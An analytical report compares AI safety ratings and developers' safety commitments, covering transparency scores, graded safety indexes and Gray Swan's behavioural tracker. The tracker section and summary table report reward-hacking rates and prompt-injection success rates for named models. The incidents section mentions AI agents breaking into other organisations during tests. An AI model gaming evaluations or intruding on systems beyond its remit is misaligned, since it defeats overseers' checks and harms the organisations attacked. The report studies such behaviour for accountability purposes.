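Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. Researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies, which averaged 40, a significant drop from the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI scored 14 and, according to the same article, shared no information about its training data, its models' risks or how it reduces them.

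IBM scored highest, with 95, followed by the business software company Writer with 72, according to Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. Neither competes to build the most powerful models. The index also covers matters such as environmental impact, so a high score shows openness rather than safety, though openness helps outsiders judge safety.

Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that it had finalised all scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his work. That is a reasonable way to handle the conflict of interest, and disclosing it lets readers decide for themselves.

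#### A tracker of how models behave

Those three ratings rely mostly on documents. Gray Swan, the security company that has worked with CAISI and UK AISI, has introduced a Frontier Hazard Tracker that tests models directly on 17 indicators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports the tracker's reward hacking rates as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

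Google had the best results on another indicator, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. These attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the weakest model, an open model from Nvidia. The same company can therefore rank near the top or the bottom, depending on the hazard and on which of its models the testers choose.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public assessments and controls the conclusions. However, it has commercial ties to the industry. It developed 12 other safety tests with Nvidia, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia's poor result is some evidence against favouritism, but OpenAI's excellent result needs confirmation from a group without ties to OpenAI.

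### Why the ratings disagree

Google DeepMind scored well above Meta in the AI Safety Index, with 2.01 points to 1.32, but SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher, with 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The index also covers much that SaferAI leaves out, such as research and outside testing.

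The index's grades support this explanation. Its reviewers gave Google DeepMind and Meta almost the same grade for safety frameworks (C and C-), but the gap was much wider in risk assessment (C+ and D+) and information sharing (B- and D+).

SaferAI's order also depends on its weights. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta on treating risks, by 27% to 20%, and lower in the other three areas. If treating risks counted twice as much as each of the others, the scores would be:

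- **Google DeepMind:** (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) ÷ 5 = 21.8%
- **Meta:** (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 21.0%

Google DeepMind would then be ahead. Good arguments support either set of weights, so a lead of one percentage point means very little.

Agreement between ratings can also be misleading. For its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. If both organisations rate a framework highly, this is weaker evidence than two independent high ratings would be.

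### How to test a claim of safety leadership

Seven questions apply to any signal, whether it is a grade, a certificate or a signature:

- **Who issued it?** Anthropic is the only source for its claim that CAISI researchers praised its safeguards, so this counts as a company statement.
- **Who paid?** A company pays for its own ISO certificate. Non-profit raters have donors, and readers should look up who they are.
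- **What did the issuer examine?** It could be a model, a policy document, a company's daily practice or nothing at all.
- **Could a firm fail?** A signature usually requires only willingness to sign.
- **Has any firm failed?** If nobody ever does, the standard may be too low.
- **How old is it?** The latest transparency index assessed OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which both companies have since replaced.
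- **Can the issuer withdraw it?** A rating that reviewers update twice a year can fall, while an old announcement stays on a company's website.

The table applies the same signals to five developers. Its second column gives what the issuer examined and whether a firm could fail.

| Signal and date | Examined; could a firm fail? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
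| CAISI agreement, May 2026 | Models; no pass mark | Yes | Yes | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, September 2026 | Nothing at signing | Signed | Signed | Signed (as Google) | Declined | Safety chapter only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing at signing | Signed | Signed | Signed (as Google) | Signed | Signed |
| AI Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 | Company practices; yes, and three did | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
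| SaferAI, December 2025 | Safety framework; no pass mark | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Wrote its own report for the transparency index, December 2025 | Disclosure; no pass mark | No | Yes | Yes (as Google) | Yes | No |
| Reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, late 2026 | One model's behaviour; no pass mark | 4.1% | 0.8% | 62.8% | Not reported | 50.9% |
| Evidence against | | Dropped its original pause pledge; models broke into three organisations during tests | Weakened its pause pledge; agents attacked Hugging Face | Weakened its pause pledge; unclear who can stop a release | Weakened its pause pledge; enforced a non-disparagement agreement | Released Grok 4 without the promised model card; removed thresholds from its framework |

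All five companies signed the accord, so it doesn't help a reader choose among them. The AI Safety Index distinguishes them better because its reviewers were willing to fail companies. But even an F has no legal effect, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The transparency row also needs careful reading because researchers compiled the reports on six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from what they could find, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Anthropic nevertheless got the AI Safety Index's highest grade for information sharing, a B+, partly because it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave.

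### Changes to developers' own safety commitments

Developers can also weaken the commitments that earned them their reputation. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer makes that promise in its original form. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. Anthropic argues that the risk depends on every frontier developer, and that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind while the others continued.

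A pause by one careful company might do little to reduce the total risk, and it would leave the most advanced models with companies that care less about safety. But every developer can use the same reasoning, and if each will pause only when the others do, nobody pauses. A promise to pause on that condition therefore gives no protection in a race, when it would be most needed. A developer could at least specify in advance which danger would make it stop, what its competitors would have to do, and who would decide whether they had done it.

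OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. In each case, the support is conditional on other companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time under terms outsiders can verify. The statements don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would settle disputes.

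xAI's change concerned the point at which a model counts as dangerous. Its draft framework set specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests, and the final version left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a retreat.

Law may not stop developers from weakening their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) argues that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes existing promises more credible but also gives the developer a reason to make vaguer ones. A rule that set the minimum content of a framework would deal with this better than a penalty for breaking whatever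 the company chose to write.

### When one government sends opposite signals

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). In May, another government body, CAISI, still had an active testing partnership with Anthropic and was relying on the company's cooperation to study dangerous models.

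The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the military, as a customer, wants to know whether a supplier will let it use a product as it wishes, while CAISI wants to know what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic lost a contract because it had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company can be an inconvenient military supplier because it insists on limits that it considers necessary for safety. The label and the partnership with CAISI are therefore equally weak evidence about whether Anthropic's models are safe.

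The Pentagon thought Anthropic restricted military use too much, but the AI Safety Index's reviewers thought the company restricted it too little. They objected to its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed many civilians. Asked about such a strike, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used the system but that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

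Disagreement between agencies is useful as long as each one explains what it examined, because someone considering a purchase from Anthropic could then decide which assessment matters to them. A defence contractor has to take the Pentagon's label seriously, while a hospital would learn much more from a test of the safeguards. A single government position, which some people would prefer, would be easier for customers, but it could also put pressure on CAISI to make its technical findings fit a political decision.

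### Whether recognition tracks safer conduct

There are too few frontier developers to settle this statistically. Four of the five companies in the table have a reported reward-hacking result, and their order in the AI Safety Index partly matches their order in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in both, and Google DeepMind and xAI take the bottom two, but the order within each pair is reversed. If the grades and test results were unrelated, a match at least this close would occur by chance about one time in five (5 of the 24 possible orders). The results also cover only one model per company, and Google's was from its cheaper Flash line.

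The summer's incidents seem to count against the ratings, because the two highest-rated companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were responsible for the best-known cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations. The index's reviewers had evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before either company disclosed these attacks, so Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C don't reflect them.

The number of known incidents is a poor measure of safety, because it also depends on how hard a developer looks for incidents and how many it discloses. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses 75% of those it detects. The public hears about 6. Another has 20 incidents, detects 30% and discloses a third of those, so the public hears about only 2. The second developer appears safer despite having twice as many incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have more incidents partly because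 they run more powerful agents in more demanding tests.

#### The case that ratings reward real investment

Some practices that earn high grades cost money and can embarrass the company. Outside testers may find a flaw just before a launch, and a trial with human volunteers may show that a model helps people do something dangerous. The AI Safety Index gives credit for doing this work, not just for promising it. OpenAI now leads in risk assessment because it evaluates a broader range of dangers and works with various outside testers.

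Ratings also make it harder for companies to claim that a precaution is impractical, because readers can see when a competitor has already adopted it. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for managing risk, and most developers scored zero on that criterion. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest index, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. The rating may not have caused this improvement, but raters hope to encourage such changes.

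#### The case that they reward publicity or large budgets

A company can also improve its rating by writing better documents. SaferAI gives credit for commitments that may never affect a decision, and the Future of Life Institute can't check whether company reports are true. Anthropic's overall score rose slightly between the summer editions of 2025 and 2026, from 2.64 to 2.66, even though the company dropped its best-known safety promise in between. Improvements elsewhere may have made up for this, but the scores suggest that a broad average can hide a major change.

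Large companies can afford specialists to write frameworks, run trials and answer surveys, but a large budget helps only if the company chooses to spend it on this work. SaferAI gave Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, a lower score than G42's. xAI, which could also afford a substantial safety team, is near the bottom of all three document-based ratings.

A high rating is fairly good evidence that a developer is more open and has better procedures than its peers, but much weaker evidence that its next model will behave safely. A very low rating is often more useful, because outsiders have no good reason to trust that a company is safe when it publishes little and doesn't answer questions.

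### What a smaller or open-weight developer can do

Mistral, which publishes open models, came last in the AI Safety Index. It told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit. For example, one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once they have the weights.

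That doesn't explain most of the result, because an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers just as a closed one can. Mistral promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, but SaferAI had not found one by December 2025. Open-weight models also pose real risks. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that they did worst in Gray Swan's tests.

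A small company can start with a short framework that names the person responsible for risk, says who can stop a release and sets measurable limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from several smaller developers, including Magic, Naver and Cohere, that the company could use as examples. SaferAI gave all three scores of 11% or less, so a newcomer should take the strongest provisions from each framework rather than copy one whole. It should also leave out any promise it lacks the resources to keep.

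Disclosure costs less than a laboratory trial, and IBM and Writer showed that a company can do it well without a frontier model. A small developer can write its own report for the transparency index, answer the Future of Life Institute's survey and keep a public record of every change to its framework. Z.ai, which answered the survey, scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, a far larger company that didn't.

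Open-weight developers have to do their most careful testing before release, because they can't recall a model that people have downloaded. They should test the model both as released and after someone has tried to train its safeguards away, and consider leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If the model is no better at dangerous tasks than older models anyone can download, the developer should publish that comparison, with the exact version and the number of attempts. A customer or government evaluator would learn more from it than from a long policy written for a much more powerful model.
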